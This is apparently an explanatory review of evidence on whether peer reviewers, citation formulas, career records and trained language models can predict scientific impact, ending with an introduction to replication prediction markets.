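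Reviewers for other funders agree more. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 in nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. With these reliabilities, the correlation between scores and outcomes could be no higher than about 0.4 to 0.7.

The most favourable results come from the European Union's Marie Curie grants. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts, nearly always three per proposal. It suggests that this may be partly because most proposals were strong and got high scores, which left less room for reviewers to differ. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* found that all three reviewers came within 10 points of one another for 25% of 50,727 later proposals. If individual reviewers'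 scores had the same standard deviation as the final scores, about 11 points, three scores picked at random from different proposals would be that close about a fifth of the time. Individual scores probably varied more, which would make chance agreement rarer, but counting near-matches is still a generous way to measure agreement.

Nobody has found a simple way to predict when reviewers will disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and examined factors including reviewers' experience and expertise, the research area and the type of application. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed slightly less, but most of the associations were small.

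### The NeurIPS experiments

The largest experiments on duplicate review come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers there judge finished papers, so they have more information than a grant panel. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the programme, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023) repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received 9,122 submissions, more than five times as many as in 2014. They did not tell the committees which papers were duplicates.

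| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two sets of reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

If NeurIPS had run its review again with different reviewers, about half the accepted papers would have changed. The committees still did much better than chance, since two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would reject 77% of each other's choices. The actual committees disagreed on 23% of all papers, but many decisions were close, and the rate fell to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted papers marked as borderline by the committees as agreements. However, the 23% disagreement rate also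 counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, although neither committee reached a decision on them. Without those papers, the rate is 27%, compared with 39% by chance.

Committees agree more about rejected papers than accepted ones, and grant reviewers show the same pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best-scored. Much of the difference follows from how often submissions are rejected, so it does not by itself show that reviewers recognise bad work more easily than good work. If a committee rejects 77% of papers, a second one that rejects the same share at random will confirm 77% of the rejections and only 23% of the acceptances.

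The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention, the other chose 25, and they had three in common. By chance they would have had about one in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. They note that choosing papers for special attention also depends on matters of taste, such as whether a paper will interest a broad audience.

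The imperfect correlation between the committees' scores is enough to explain the turnover in accepted papers. If scores follow a bell curve, two committees whose average scores correlate at 0.55 and who each accept the top quarter will share about 51% of their choices, almost exactly what happened in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence's simulation predicted more overlap, between 61% and 63%, and they attribute the gap partly to the small sample. They estimated that half of the variation in a reviewer's score, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, reflected a view the other reviewers shared. Averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75, well above the 0.55 they observed. Some of the agreement they measured may have come from reviewers talking to each other, as it might have in Pier's panels, rather than from similar judgements of quality. The 2021 data fit this explanation.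 Scores from the two committees correlated at 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end, so weeks of discussion brought the committees hardly any closer.

Authors disagree about their own papers, so carelessness among overworked reviewers can't be the whole explanation either. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a survey in which the median author gave a submission a 70% chance of acceptance, when about a quarter were accepted. When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

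### Did the better-scored papers get more citations?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared papers' average review scores with the logarithm of their citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05 (standard error 0.05), so they found no sign that a higher score meant more impact. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers by searching for similar titles with the same contact author. Among these, the correlation was 0.22 (standard error 0.04). They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

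Some of the difference arises because the accepted papers were roughly the top quarter by score, so their scores varied less, which lowers the correlation. If scores follow a bell curve and an extra point predicts the same proportional gain in citations at every score, a correlation of 0.22 among the bottom three quarters implies about 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors lower. The scores probably did become less informative near the top, but comparing the two correlations directly overstates the evidence for this.

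Part of the 0.22 for rejected papers could reflect where they ended up. A rejected paper with decent scores might soon appear at another major conference, while one with poor scores might remain an online preprint that few people read. Reviewers also missed at least one major success, a rejected paper that collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

These correlations are low mainly because even the judgements reviewers agree on are only weakly related to later citations. Disagreement between committees matters less. With agreement of 0.55, a score could still correlate with citations at up to 0.74, and averaging an unlimited number of reviewers would raise the 0.22 only to perhaps 0.3 or a little more. The weak relationship may be reasonable, since the conference asked reviewers to judge rigour and clarity as well as importance.

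NeurIPS asked reviewers separately whether a paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, the answers correlated with citations at 0.16, which is weak but better than the main score. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract readers. The correlation could also arise because popular topics have more reviewers who know them well and more people to cite the papers.

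### Manuscripts that journals turned away

Studies of journals follow rejected work over a wider range of fields. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three medical journals in 2003 and 2004. PNAS's *In This Issue* (2015) identifies the journals as *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. By the time of the study, 808 had been published somewhere.

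Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations, on average, than those they rejected after review. Lower reviewer scores also went with fewer citations, among both accepted and rejected manuscripts. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

Rejecting all of the top 14 papers doesn't show that the editors did worse than chance, because journals this selective reject nearly everything. If they had accepted 8% of the 808 papers at random, they would have missed all of the top 14 about 31% of the time ($0.92^{14}$). The result is still evidence against a strong ability to spot exceptional papers. If each of the 14 had had three times the average chance of acceptance, the journals would have missed them all only about 2% of the time. Publication in *The Lancet* also brings a paper readers, which should have helped the accepted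 papers reach the top 14.

At NIH, by contrast, Li and Agha found that grant scores were best at predicting the most cited papers. One difference is that editors, rather than expert reviewers, made most of the serious mistakes at the medical journals. Editors have to read quickly, and they make most of the decisions at prestigious journals. At *Science*, they reject about 80% of submissions before review, according to the University of Vermont.

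A simple comparison of accepted and rejected papers exaggerates editors' skill, because publication in a prestigious journal itself attracts citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* instead compares each rejected manuscript with other papers in the journal that eventually published it, so that journal's prestige can't explain the difference. The rejected manuscripts received only 40% as many citations as the median paper there. They fell short for 93% of the rejecting journals, and by more when the rejecting journal had a higher impact factor. Some of the gap may reflect poor fit, since many of the other papers were written with the publishing journal's readers in mind.

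Citation averages can also mislead in the other direction. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that articles in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* averaged 34 citations, while manuscripts the journal rejected that later appeared elsewhere averaged 14. Of the rejected manuscripts, 57% went to journals with a higher impact factor, and only 38% of these beat the average for the journal that had rejected them. But citations are so skewed that well under half of the papers in most journals beat their own journal's average, so these manuscripts may have been about as successful as the articles it published.

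Some of the better evidence that referees can predict impact comes from economics. *What Do Editors Maximize?* (2020), by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna, studied submissions to four economics journals. It used citation counts from Google Scholar, which also covers papers that were never published in a journal. Referees' recommendations helped predict later citations. Together with the evidence from medical journals, this suggests that referees add useful information on average, even where the review process as a whole misses the biggest successes.

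### Do reviewers mark down novel ideas?

Averaging scores from more reviewers reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias the reviewers share, such as a dislike of unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for this bias during a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for new ideas about endocrine disease and received 150 short proposals. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school as evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators worked alone, without knowing who had written the proposals, and rated each one's likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 to 10.

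As in the duplicate-review experiments, evaluators' opinions varied widely. Differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between evaluators for 19%.

Boudreau and colleagues measured the intellectual distance between proposals and evaluators. A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. The researchers compared these terms with the ones attached to each evaluator's publications, then ranked all the pairs from closest match to most distant.

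Evaluators gave lower scores when they knew the subject better. Those who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. Scores rose by about another point (1.10, or 0.86 after adjusting for how generous each evaluator was) from the evaluators whose expertise was closest to the proposal to those whose expertise was most distant. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so differences between the proposals can't explain the gap.

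Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. They found no sign that evaluators were marking proposals down to protect their own research areas, since the effect was no stronger for the very closest matches or for senior researchers. When they ranked proposals by the closest expert's score instead of the average, the typical proposal moved 32 places out of 150, compared with about 50 if the list were shuffled at random. They argue that the experts' ranking was more discerning, but they had no outcomes to check this against.

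Closeness to a reviewer's own work can also help an applicant. Boudreau and colleagues discuss a study by Danielle Li (2015), which found that NIH committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members' work. The committees' decisions on those proposals also tracked a citation-based measure of quality more closely than their other decisions did, so they seemed both biased towards this work and better informed about it. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them together, which may be why closeness helped applicants there but hurt them in the blinded competition.

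### The size of the novelty penalty

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its index terms had never appeared together in an earlier paper in PubMed, a database of about 21 million biomedical articles. After many adjustments, the most novel proposal was predicted to score 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64), where the standard deviation of scores was 2.6. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for this result. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novel ones scored higher.

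This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on distance, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Without the adjustments, the penalty is 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is large only after adjusting for the topic, the applicant's publications and citations, and proposal features such as the number of figures. Boudreau and colleagues had these details only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 scores. With about 14 evaluators per proposal, those scores cover roughly 50 proposals, and novelty varies only between proposals. They argue that the controls capture most differences in quality, because the controls explain nearly as much of the variation in scores as estimating a separate effect for each proposal. But with so few proposals, a long list of controls can explain most of the differences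 between them even if it omits the factors that matter. The result is suggestive, but the exact size of the penalty deserves little weight.

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), by Pierre Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt, found a similar pattern with far more data. It examined whether scientists who took risks with an NIH R01 grant were less likely to have it renewed. The measures of risk included moving away from one's earlier work and producing papers with extreme citation outcomes. Riskier grants were renewed less often on every measure, after adjusting for the investigator, the grant and the institution.

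### Does novel work deserve lower scores?

Low scores for novel proposals might be justified if novel projects fail more often, and Boudreau and colleagues accept that they can't rule out lower expected results for novel work. But they question this explanation. The results of novel projects should vary more, so if the scores reflected their true prospects, one might expect evaluators to disagree more about them, and they didn't. This is not a strong objection, because evaluators can agree on a project's expected value even when its result is very uncertain, just as people can agree on the value of a lottery ticket.

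But a higher failure rate alone doesn't justify the penalty. Suppose a conventional project reliably gets 100 citations, while a novel one has a 90% chance of getting 10 and a 10% chance of getting 1,500. The novel project will usually get fewer citations, but its average is 159. The medical school asked evaluators about impact, not the probability of success. Defending their scores therefore requires evidence that the most novel proposals have less impact on average, including the rare successes.

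Published papers give some reason to doubt that. *Bias against novelty in science* (Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, 2017) classed papers as novel if their reference lists combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers had more variable citation counts and were more likely to be among the most cited in the long run. But they took longer to gain recognition and tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors.

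But these papers had already survived funding decisions and peer review. If reviewers hold unusual ideas to a higher standard, the ones that get through will be better than the ones that don't, so their success is weak evidence about the average novel proposal. Azoulay and Greenblatt's renewal rates are also inconclusive, because panels would also renew risky grants less often if they correctly judged that the next stage would go badly.

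A fairer test would compare novel and conventional projects that received the same score and the same funding. The novel projects should have more impact on average if reviewers underrate novelty, and about the same impact if the lower scores are justified. The study would need to include enough projects to have some of the rare large successes, and to follow them all for many years. Counting citations for only three years would tend to make the reviewers' low scores look justified, because much of the recognition for novel work would not have arrived yet.

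## Early citations, career records and models that read the paper

Predictions of impact can draw on reviewers' opinions or on existing data, such as a paper's first few years of citations or an applicant's publication record. In 2026, two research teams also trained language models to predict, from a short description of a piece of research, how often others would cite it or what rank of journal would publish it.

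A funder can look up an applicant's career record before awarding a grant, but early citations come too late to guide a first award. If a project starts in 2026 and its first paper appears in 2028, a forecast that needs five years of citations can't be made until 2033.

### A formula for citation histories

In *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, Wang, Song and Barabási (2013) proposed that three things determine how fast a paper gathers citations. A paper that already has many citations is more visible, so it attracts more. A paper's ideas also age as later work absorbs them. Papers also differ in how strongly other scientists respond to them, which Wang and colleagues call fitness. They infer a paper's fitness from the citations it receives rather than trying to judge its quality directly.

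Multiplying the three together gives the rate at which a paper with $c$ citations gains new ones:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \lambda \,(c+m)\, P(t)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the paper's fitness and $P(t)$ is an ageing curve that rises after publication, peaks and then slowly declines. The constant $m$ acts as a head start, without which a paper with no citations could never get its first. Dividing both sides by $c+m$ and adding up over time gives the model's main formula:

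$$c(t) = m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}-1\right)$$

- $c(t)$ is the number of citations a paper has received by time $t$ after publication.
- $m$ is the average number of references in a new paper. Wang and colleagues set it to 30 for every paper, and report that the choice doesn't affect their results.
- $\lambda$ is fitness relative to other papers, and also absorbs the growth of the scientific literature.
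- $\mu$, or immediacy, sets how soon citations arrive. The typical time is about $e^\mu$.
- $\sigma$, or longevity, sets how spread out they are.
- $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

As time passes, $\Phi$ approaches 1 and the total approaches $m(e^\lambda-1)$. With $m=30$, a paper with $\lambda=1$ eventually receives about 52 citations, and one with $\lambda=2$ about 192. Immediacy and longevity affect when the citations come but not the final total.

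The table gives the formula's values for three papers that differ only in fitness, with $e^\mu$ set to five years and $\sigma$ to 1.

| Fitness | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1$ | 6 | 19 | 34 | 49 | 52 |
| $\lambda=2$ | 13 | 52 | 106 | 176 | 192 |
| $\lambda=3$ | 21 | 104 | 260 | 510 | 573 |

The fittest paper ends up with 11 times as many citations as the least fit, but after two years it has less than four times as many. Early counts therefore understate the eventual differences in citations between papers, even if every paper follows the formula exactly.

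Early citations also reflect how quickly a paper gets noticed. A journal's impact factor counts only citations to its papers from the previous two years. The impact factor of *Cell* fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 over the next decade, while that of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 28.7 to 50. Yet Wang and colleagues estimated that the expected lifetime citations of a typical *Cell* paper rose from 366 in 1996 to 573 in 2005. Those citations also took longer to arrive, typically 4 years instead of 2.4, so fewer of them fell inside the two-year window.

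### How well the formula predicted

Wang and colleagues showed that the formula fits the citation histories of 7,775 physics papers that each received more than 30 citations within 30 years. A good fit isn't surprising, because the formula has three adjustable numbers for each paper and cumulative citation curves are usually smooth. Prediction is a harder test, and they tried it on papers published in the *Physical Review* journals in the 1960s. They estimated each paper's $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from its first years of citations, then forecast its total citations 30 years after publication.

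The actual citation count fell within two standard deviations of the forecast for 93.5% of the papers. According to the main text, these forecasts used five years of data, but according to the chart's caption they used ten, which would make the task considerably easier. The test also covered only the 4,492 papers that had received at least 10 citations in their first five years, so it excluded papers that started slowly.

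The 93.5% is also weak evidence that the forecasts were precise. Each paper's forecast had its own standard deviation, which was larger when the forecast was more uncertain. If errors follow a bell curve and the forecaster knows how large they tend to be, about 95% of outcomes will fall within two standard deviations, even if the errors are huge. So the figure is mainly evidence that the forecasts were well calibrated.

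The comparison with older growth formulas is better evidence that the model adds something. Wang and colleagues tested the logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves, which researchers have used to describe the spread of new products. In all three, citations fall off much faster than they really do. For more than half the papers, the real citation count was over two standard deviations above these models' forecasts.

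The obvious simple method is to assume that papers with more citations now will have more later, but none of the three rivals did this. Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks compared the formula with that method in a 2014 comment in *Science*. (This Jian Wang also co-wrote the study of novelty described above. A different Wang led the work on the formula.) When they repeated the analysis, almost 15% of papers got absurdly large parameter values and correspondingly large errors. They concluded that the model predicted worse than a paper's short-term citations alone.

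The formula helps explain such failures because fitness sits in an exponent. Raising $\lambda$ from 3 to 3.3 adds more than a third to the predicted total, and at $\lambda=10$ the total is over 660,000 citations. A few years of noisy data are often not enough to distinguish a paper with moderate fitness whose citations are peaking from one with enormous fitness whose citations have barely started to grow.

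In their reply, Wang, Song and Barabási, with Hua-Wei Shen, blamed overfitting, in which a model fits random noise as if it were a pattern. The standard remedy is to pull each paper's estimates towards values typical of other papers. They reported that the model beat the simple method with or without this correction. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of error measure, since a few very inaccurate forecasts can greatly raise the average error even when the typical forecast is accurate. Even so, anyone using the formula needs the correction, and the problem was not apparent from the original 93.5% figure.

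Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, argue separately that Wang and colleagues made a mathematical mistake when they derived the formula from their assumptions. If they are right, the explanation of why papers follow the curve would be in doubt, but the forecasts would be just as accurate, because Wang and colleagues checked those against real citations.

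### Papers that early citations miss

Early citations predict impact least well for the papers a funder would most like to identify. Wang and colleagues found that early and later citation counts correlate for most papers, but the correlation breaks down for those most cited in the long run. For papers with at least 400 citations after 30 years, predictions based on the two-year count were too low.

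In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) studied 4,669 papers published in American Physical Society journals between 1960 and 1968. They argue that even the best forecasting methods, given ten years of citations, are very likely to fail to predict the 50-year citation totals of highly cited papers. After ten years, the future classics didn't look different from other papers. Reia and Fontanari conclude that citation counts are no use for evaluating papers, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Citation counts may still separate ordinary papers from ones nobody uses, even if they can't identify future classics.

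Late recognition can also come from events that no one could predict from a paper's citation history. Wang and colleagues mention superconductivity papers that gained new readers after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. They also mention the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi, whose work on random networks drew wide attention four decades after publication, when other scientists began to study real networks.

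In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Qing Ke, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues measured how common it is for papers to go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited. For each of 22 million papers, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its peak year. The further a paper's yearly citations fell below that line, and the longer they stayed there, the higher its "beauty coefficient". The 1935 article in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete has a very high coefficient.

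Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. Extreme cases are rare, as the 0.01% figure quoted earlier suggests, but any such percentage depends on the cutoff chosen. Many more papers are recognised moderately late, and a forecast made after five years will tend to undervalue these too, although by less.

### Predicting careers

An applicant's earlier papers have usually had time to gather some citations. *Future impact: Predicting scientific success* (2012), by Daniel Acuna, Stefano Allesina and Konrad Kording, is the best-known attempt to forecast careers from such records. It predicts a scientist's future h-index, the largest number $h$ such that the scientist has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. The formula uses the scientist's current h-index, number of papers, years since the first paper, number of different journals and number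 of papers in leading journals. For neuroscientists, it accounted for about two thirds of the variation in h-index five years later.

That looks far better than any grant score partly because an h-index, like a citation total, can never fall, so the future value includes the current one. Suppose scientists' current h-indices have a standard deviation of 8, and each scientist gains a random number of points over five years, with a standard deviation of 3. The current h-index would account for $64/(64+9)$, or 88%, of the variation in the future one, even though nobody could predict which scientists would gain more than others.

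Orion Penner, Raj Pan and colleagues made this objection in *On the predictability of future impact in science* (2013), after applying the same approach to 762 careers in physics, biology and mathematics. They found that cumulative measures made the models seem much more accurate than they were. Accuracy also depended heavily on how long a scientist had been publishing, and was lowest for young researchers, whose records already give hiring committees and funders the least information.

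Even a complete record of a scientist's past couldn't be used to predict when their best work will come. Roberta Sinatra, Dashun Wang and colleagues found in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016) that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence. Scientists often produce their best-known work fairly early in their careers, mainly because they publish more papers then.

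Under this rule, the chance that at least one of a scientist's next ten papers will beat all their earlier ones depends only on how many they have already published. It is 50% for someone with ten papers and 20% for someone with 40. A beginner's personal best may be modest, so this isn't a reason for funders to prefer beginners.

Random timing is also compatible with lasting differences between scientists. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, a paper's impact is the product of luck and a personal factor, $Q$, which stays stable throughout a career. A high $Q$ raises the expected impact of all of a scientist's papers, so their whole record is much more informative than a single hit, which may owe more to luck than to $Q$. Estimating $Q$ with any confidence takes many papers, so this approach also works worst for people applying for their first grant.

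### Language models trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to give language models a human reader's ability to judge a paper on the day it appears. They took 2.1 million pre-2025 papers from the preprint server arXiv and matched them into 720,341 pairs by subfield and approximate date. In each pair, one paper had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. About 83% of the pairs came from physics.

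The model read the titles and abstracts of both papers, wrote out its reasoning and chose the paper it predicted would have more citations. Tong and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. In the tests, it judged each pair twice, once in each order, and had to choose the right paper both times to be counted as correct. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero.

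These are the results for their larger main model, a version of the open model Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same years as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 only | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
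| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The results for papers from September to December 2025 are the most convincing. The version of Qwen3 that Tong and colleagues used came out at the end of July 2025, so its original training data can't have included those papers or reactions to them. The model they trained still did almost as well on them as on older work.

Large commercial models were about as good without any special training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the older papers, 11 pairs out of 1,000 behind the trained model, and it was ahead in computer science, with 87.5% against 83.5%. Tong and colleagues didn't report a GPT-5.4 score for the 2025 papers. It may have had an unfair advantage on the older papers, since its training data could include later articles that praise or build on them.

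The accuracy figures would be lower for papers picked at random. In the main test and the test on 2025 papers, one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, which excluded close calls. The conference test was easier still, because it compared submissions from the top and bottom tenth by review score. The figures also aren't comparable with the AUC of 0.54 that Fang and colleagues found for NIH percentiles. That AUC covered close calls, and NIH's reviewers had to judge projects before the work was done.

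The test on later papers also did not measure long-term impact, because Tong and colleagues counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. Early citations are an unreliable guide to the papers that matter most in the long run.

### Language models trained on journal rankings

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained language models to predict the standing of the journal that published a paper. They object to training on citations, partly because a prestigious journal attracts citations whatever the paper's merits. In each of eight fields, experts sorted journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". Another language model condensed articles from those journals into pitches of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, authors and journal. Gong and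 colleagues trained the models on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field and tested them on other articles, all published after June 2025.

The test sets contained equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would score 25%.

| Field | Best trained model | Best untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
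| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who on average put 36.2% of the pitches in the right tier. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. The majority vote of 174 junior researchers was about as accurate, at 40.8%. Eleven leading AI models averaged 31.1%.

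The AI models could often tell stronger ideas from weaker ones, despite their poor scores on the four-tier task. On that task, six of the eleven never used the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the articles in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which was better, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 chose correctly 74% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training GPT-4.1 on the journal tiers raised its score on this comparison task from 76.0% to 84.3%. Much of the trained models' large advantage on the four-tier task therefore came from learning where the boundaries between tiers lay.

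The experts probably faced the same difficulty. They hardly agreed on exact tiers (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.047, where 0 is chance) but agreed moderately on the order of the pitches (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.307). The trained models had learned from 4,479 examples how this list of journals divided the field. The experts had no such practice, and Gong and colleagues didn't ask them to compare pairs. The study shows the models are better at reproducing the list, but it doesn't settle whether they are better judges of research.

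Journal placement is also a questionable target for prediction, because the NeurIPS committees often disagreed and the medical journals handled the most cited manuscripts badly. A model that imitated editors perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit a bias toward incremental work.

### Do the models learn fashion, topic or prestige?

A model could predict citations or journals well without recognising good research, by learning which subjects are popular and which authors are famous.

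Prestige is the easiest of these to test. Tong and colleagues' model is not given author names, but it might identify a well-known group from its writing style or the names of its systems. To check for this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs of papers, each pair by the same computer scientist and from the same subfield and quarter. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by at least eight percentage points. The co-authors could differ, but prestige is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

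To check whether the model was relying on topic alone, Tong and colleagues tested it on 245 pairs of papers whose titles and abstracts had similar meanings according to a separate language model. The improvement was again at least eight points, so the model had learned more than which broad subjects people cite. Other results suggest that much of what it learned was specific to each field. When the larger model was trained on computer science alone, it did almost as well in that field as the version trained on all the data (82.7% against 83.5%), but in other fields it improved only about a third to a half as much. In biology, which was absent from the training data, the gain was under six points. A smaller model reached only 56.3% in biology, even though the pairs had very large citation gaps.

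Topic is a much bigger problem in the journal study. Its list of psychology journals puts the *Journal of Environmental Psychology* in the second tier, the *Journal of Happiness Studies* and a gerontology journal in the third, and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* in the fourth. Two of the four top-tier journals mostly publish reviews. A model that recognised a pitch about ageing, or a summary of earlier research, could often guess the tier regardless of the quality of the idea. This may be why accuracy was by far the highest in psychology. In economics, where the top journals are general and many lower-ranked ones are specialised, the best model identified 80% of the bottom-tier articles but only 46% of those from the top five journals.

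Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues revealed a paper's tier, untrained models would have used them too. But an untrained model has no information that this list ranks environmental psychology above gerontology, and it could learn this from a few thousand examples. The management results are harder to explain by topic because most of the management journals cover similar topics, though some specialise, such as *Leadership Quarterly* in the third tier.

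The wording of the pitches may also matter. When Gong and colleagues shortened them to 40 to 60 words, the trained GPT-4.1 model's accuracy in management fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had apparently relied on details of phrasing or framing that the short versions left out.

Fashion is the hardest to rule out. A Qwen3 model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 articles, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent articles. The older training set was somewhat smaller, but part of the decline probably reflects changes in what journals want. Tong and colleagues' model may have benefited from information about current fashions. It was trained on papers from before 2025, but the citation counts probably included citations made during 2025, because the archive ran to December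 of that year. Those citations would have shown which subjects were becoming popular, information a forecaster at the end of 2024 wouldn't have had.

Fashion is a good clue for someone who only wants to predict citations. It is less useful to a funder whose projects will take five years, since the fashion may have passed before the results are published.

### Finished papers and new proposals

Both teams tested their models on finished research, although they describe the models as judging ideas. An abstract usually includes the findings and how well the method worked, which a grant reviewer doesn't know. Gong and colleagues' pitches are closer to a proposal because they leave out the results. Still, the researchers wrote the original articles after they knew the results, and could choose a framing to suit them. Gong and colleagues say that they removed the methods as well, but one of their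 sample pitches describes a two-by-two experiment and another describes a three-wave survey of employees and their partners.

The pitches also come only from articles that a journal accepted. Many proposals lead to no publication, so a funder would have to predict a kind of failure that is missing from the models' data.

Tong and colleagues did apply their method to untried ideas. They trained a second model to propose follow-up projects to recent papers, using a trained judge model to reward its proposals. Three other language models picked its proposals over the untrained version's about 80% of the time. But nobody carried out any of the projects, and the three models were given much the same task as the judge, predicting which paper would get more citations. Their choices may therefore show only that the second model had learned to write abstracts that language models rate as likely to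 be cited.

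## Forecasts of whether published findings will replicate

Replication forecasts are about whether a finding is valid, not whether it is important, and people make them after the result exists. So even very accurate forecasts wouldn't show that anyone can pick promising projects. But they are easier to check than forecasts of impact, because most replications have a yes-or-no result.

### How a replication market works

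In a replication market, people trade contracts on a finding that another team is about to retest. Each contract pays one token if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. Success usually means a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. A trader who thinks the replication has a 70% chance of success expects to profit by buying at any price below 0.70 tokens. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so researchers read the final price as the group's estimate of the probability of success.

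With only a few dozen traders, a buyer might wait days for a seller. The four projects that Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled in *Predicting replicability* therefore used an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade. It sets prices by a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold $y$ contracts that pay on success and $n$ that pay on failure, the price of a success contract is

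$$p = \frac{e^{y/b}}{e^{y/b}+e^{n/b}}$$

where $b$ controls how many contracts it takes to move the price. Pushing the price up from $p$ to $p'$ costs $b\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p'}$ tokens.

Suppose $b$ is 100 and the price starts at 0.50. The trader buys 85 contracts, which raises the price to 0.70 and costs $100 \ln(0.5/0.3) \approx 51$ tokens. If the finding replicates, they collect 85 tokens, a profit of 34, and if it doesn't, they lose the 51. By their own estimate, they gain about 8 tokens on average. Another contract would cost more than 0.70, so they stop. Someone who thinks the chance is only 40% can now profit by betting the other way.

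The price is only a rough guide to what traders believe, because a confident trader with a small budget may run out of tokens before the price reaches their estimate, and traders can skip findings. The research team pays for the market, so participants can win money without risking their own.

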